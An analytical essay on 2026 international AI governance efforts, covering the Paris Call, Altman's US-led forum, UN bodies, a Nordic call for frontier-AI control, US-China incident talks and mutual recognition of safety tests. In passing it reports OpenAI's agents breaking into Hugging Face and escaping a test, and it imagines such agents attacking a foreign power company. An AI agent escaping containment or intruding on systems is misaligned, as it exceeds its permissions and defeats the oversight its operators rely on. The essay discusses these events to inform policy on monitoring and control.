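On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a broader text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that executives of seven companies attended. The signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) are ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway).

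Four of the ten companies are American: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. This group is much wider than the FMF's or the Accord's, but it includes no Chinese or Indian companies. Google and Meta didn't sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but neither the US nor the Chinese government signed.

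Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build ways to shut the models down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays when AI causes large-scale harm across borders. Both also promise better early warning of serious incidents.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and the call sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The wording isn't quite settled either. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version leaves the word out.

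Outsiders may gain most from a promise by the signatories to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format in a public repository. A developer in Bengaluru could then use the signatories' test methods and compare its results with theirs without signing anything. The repository wouldn't help with newly discovered weaknesses, which the signatories will presumably keep confidential.

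Indian developers could also sign, since the text is open to new endorsements and sets no capability threshold. Sarvam and BharatGen already made commitments alongside American labs at the New Delhi summit. It is less clear how a developer of open-weight models can promise a way to shut them down. Mistral signed despite releasing many open-weight models, so it may interpret the promise as covering only the models it runs itself.

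### Altman's US-led forum

The Paris Call gives companies little reason to sign beyond good publicity. Sam Altman's proposal offers access to American AI, which is a stronger incentive. He first raised the idea at the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, five days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), he asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially.

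Two weeks later, Altman described the forum in the Financial Times as "US-led". It would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would take part, and Altman said the forum could act as a check on the labs.

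One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections, and in return other states help them with civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors can check compliance by measuring a country's uranium. As SiliconANGLE points out, it is much harder to tell whether an AI lab is following the rules, because developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

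Critics object that such bargains make access depend on political loyalty. Schoemaker says this of Pax Silica and of Hassabis's framework, under which Washington would set the terms, and the objection applies at least as well to Altman's forum. Any reward for following rules is conditional, so whether the objection holds depends on the conditions. Requiring a country to test whether models can help with biological weapons before it hosts them is a safety condition, but requiring it to stop using Chinese models would be a political one unless those models had failed the same tests.

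It also matters who decides whether a country has complied. If the US Commerce Department decided, India could follow every rule and still lose access overnight, as it did in June. Published criteria and an independent appeals panel would make the offer more credible, but the American government would have to give up some of its freedom to cut countries off. In September, Altman told the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A forum that let one government control access would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

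Access is a modest reward for a country that can run Chinese open-weight models, since it provides a given level of capability only about half a year sooner. It would be worth more if Beijing's draft export rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models. Chinese developers, who build their own models, would gain even less from access.

At the G7, Macron said that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. Hassabis wanted his US-led standards body to work with "the international democratic community". India attended the G7 as a guest. Altman's forum could plausibly bring in India, Canada and France, but would be much less likely to bring in China.

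### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

All UN members can take part in the United Nations' talks on AI governance without having to qualify. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the first time that all UN members met specifically to discuss the subject. The dialogue cannot set rules. Governments such as Ethiopia's can use it to object to standards set by others, but nobody has to act on their objections.

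The UN's scientific panel can influence developers through its evidence. On 21 September it published a report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that the panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would limit an agent's tools, record and monitor its actions, and build a way to cut it off. A company in Hangzhou can adopt this advice without seeming to submit to an American competitor. Panel member Joëlle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, so the panel can draw on a lab's expertise without giving the lab a vote on rules.

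### The September call for an international institution

Also on 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that went further, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a total of 21 countries. Another country may have joined overnight, or the total may count Finland twice.

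The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

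Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders' statement isn't binding, sets up no agency and doesn't say what the thresholds would be. Testing can't be truly mandatory until a government passes a law requiring it.

The list of signatories is more encouraging than the text. South Africa, which belongs to China's WAICO, signed alongside Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to America's Pax Silica. Countries in rival groups can evidently agree that frontier AI needs international oversight. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

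At the New Delhi summit in February, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and warned against "centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. At the Security Council on 23 September, he said that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He did support international dialogue.

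China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, but it didn't sign the statement either. Its reasons aren't clear. It may have disliked the prospect of outside verification as much as Washington did, or it may not have wanted to endorse a text that mostly Western leaders had launched.

UN negotiations on cybersecurity show how slow this approach can be. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure, according to The Indian Express. The next round broke down in 2017. The General Assembly then set up two rival groups, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. The norms survived a serious falling-out between great powers, but they still aren't binding. If an AI body took 11 years to write its first rules,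 the models it set out to govern would no longer be in use.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the strongest developers. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met later that week, their governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dedicated dialogue in November.

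An incident channel could reduce the danger of misunderstanding, which is central to the security dilemma. If an American lab's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident and how to stop the agents could prevent that, if Beijing believed it.

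The channel can work only if the lab quickly tells its own government about an incident. American-led bodies could help, since SAFA plans to write rules for reporting incidents, and those reports could provide information for the channel. Chinese developers would report to Beijing, so the two countries could share the most urgent information without any company joining a foreign body.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they made most of their announcements orally, including Trump's remark about "joint guardrails". China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The record was clearer in November 2024, when the White House wrote in its summary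 of President Biden's meeting with Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel, such as which events to report or how quickly. Without such rules, each side can decide that an embarrassing accident doesn't need to be reported. The talks also don't yet cover safety tests, so they can't replace what the FMF or SAFA does.

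If the talks between the United States and China did expand to cover tests, two governments could end up setting terms for everyone. The Indian Express's commentator wants India to seek a place in any system for reporting incidents, because harm that starts elsewhere will reach Indian markets. The United States and China could include India in incident reporting without giving up much, even if they kept their talks on military AI between themselves.

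### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a wider agreement. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council in September that Britain would seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

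The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States, China and India are already full members. It also has a record of opening up narrower bodies, having pushed the Basel Committee to admit China and India in 2009. It could similarly ask SAFA or the network of national AI institutes to review their membership.

But the G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could reduce the compact to something like the New Delhi declaration. *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*, in The Brussels Times, notes that the declaration contained no binding commitments.

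The parts of the compact on human control and incident reporting have much better prospects than independent checks do. The American and Chinese governments already say that humans should stay in control, and they have agreed to tell each other about incidents. American companies accept outside auditors under the White House Accord, but they choose those auditors themselves, and neither government is likely to let foreign inspectors into its leading labs.

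### Mutual recognition of safety tests

Countries could also keep their own rules but accept each other's test results, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. If five countries each required a 30-day test, this would cut a developer's wait to sell in all of them from 150 days, with the tests taken one after another, to 30. It would most help smaller companies such as Cohere, which can't spare staff to work with five sets of evaluators.

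Mutual recognition also lets countries specialise. An American institute with access to classified information could test whether a model helps people build a nuclear weapon, while an Indian institute tested the model's safeguards in Hindi and Tamil, in both native and Roman scripts. India would then have a say because other countries needed its results, even if Sarvam never built a frontier model. India would first have to spend far more on safety testing than it has planned.

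The beginnings of such a system already exist. Several governments' AI institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though neither China nor India was a founding member. The Paris Call's signatories want the network to help make results comparable across regions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries might take different approaches to monitoring models. Mutual recognition can accommodate those differences better than a single set of global rules.

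There is a precedent in computer security, where the United States, India and about 30 other countries accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls under an arrangement called Common Criteria. China isn't a member. Recognition is generally automatic only at the lower levels of assurance, because governments want to examine the most sensitive products themselves. They would probably be just as cautious about frontier models, so recognition might begin with tests for privacy or performance in different languages and extend to cyberattack tests much later.

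The main risk of mutual recognition is that developers will choose the most lenient institute. To guard against this, two institutes could test the same model separately before agreeing to recognise each other's work. If one found a dangerous ability that the other missed, they would have to find out why before making the agreement.

Mutual recognition fits Kratsios's position that each country should regulate for its own people, so the United States might agree to it with allies. China is a harder case because it has no comparable testing institute. But its leading developers publish their weights, so an Indian or British institute could test Kimi K3 on its own machines without asking Moonshot or Beijing. A Chinese laboratory could test Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, the same way. If they used the same methods and published the results, each side could learn how far to trust the other's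 testers. Tests of closed American models would have to come later, because testing them properly requires access that Washington is unlikely to allow a Chinese institute.
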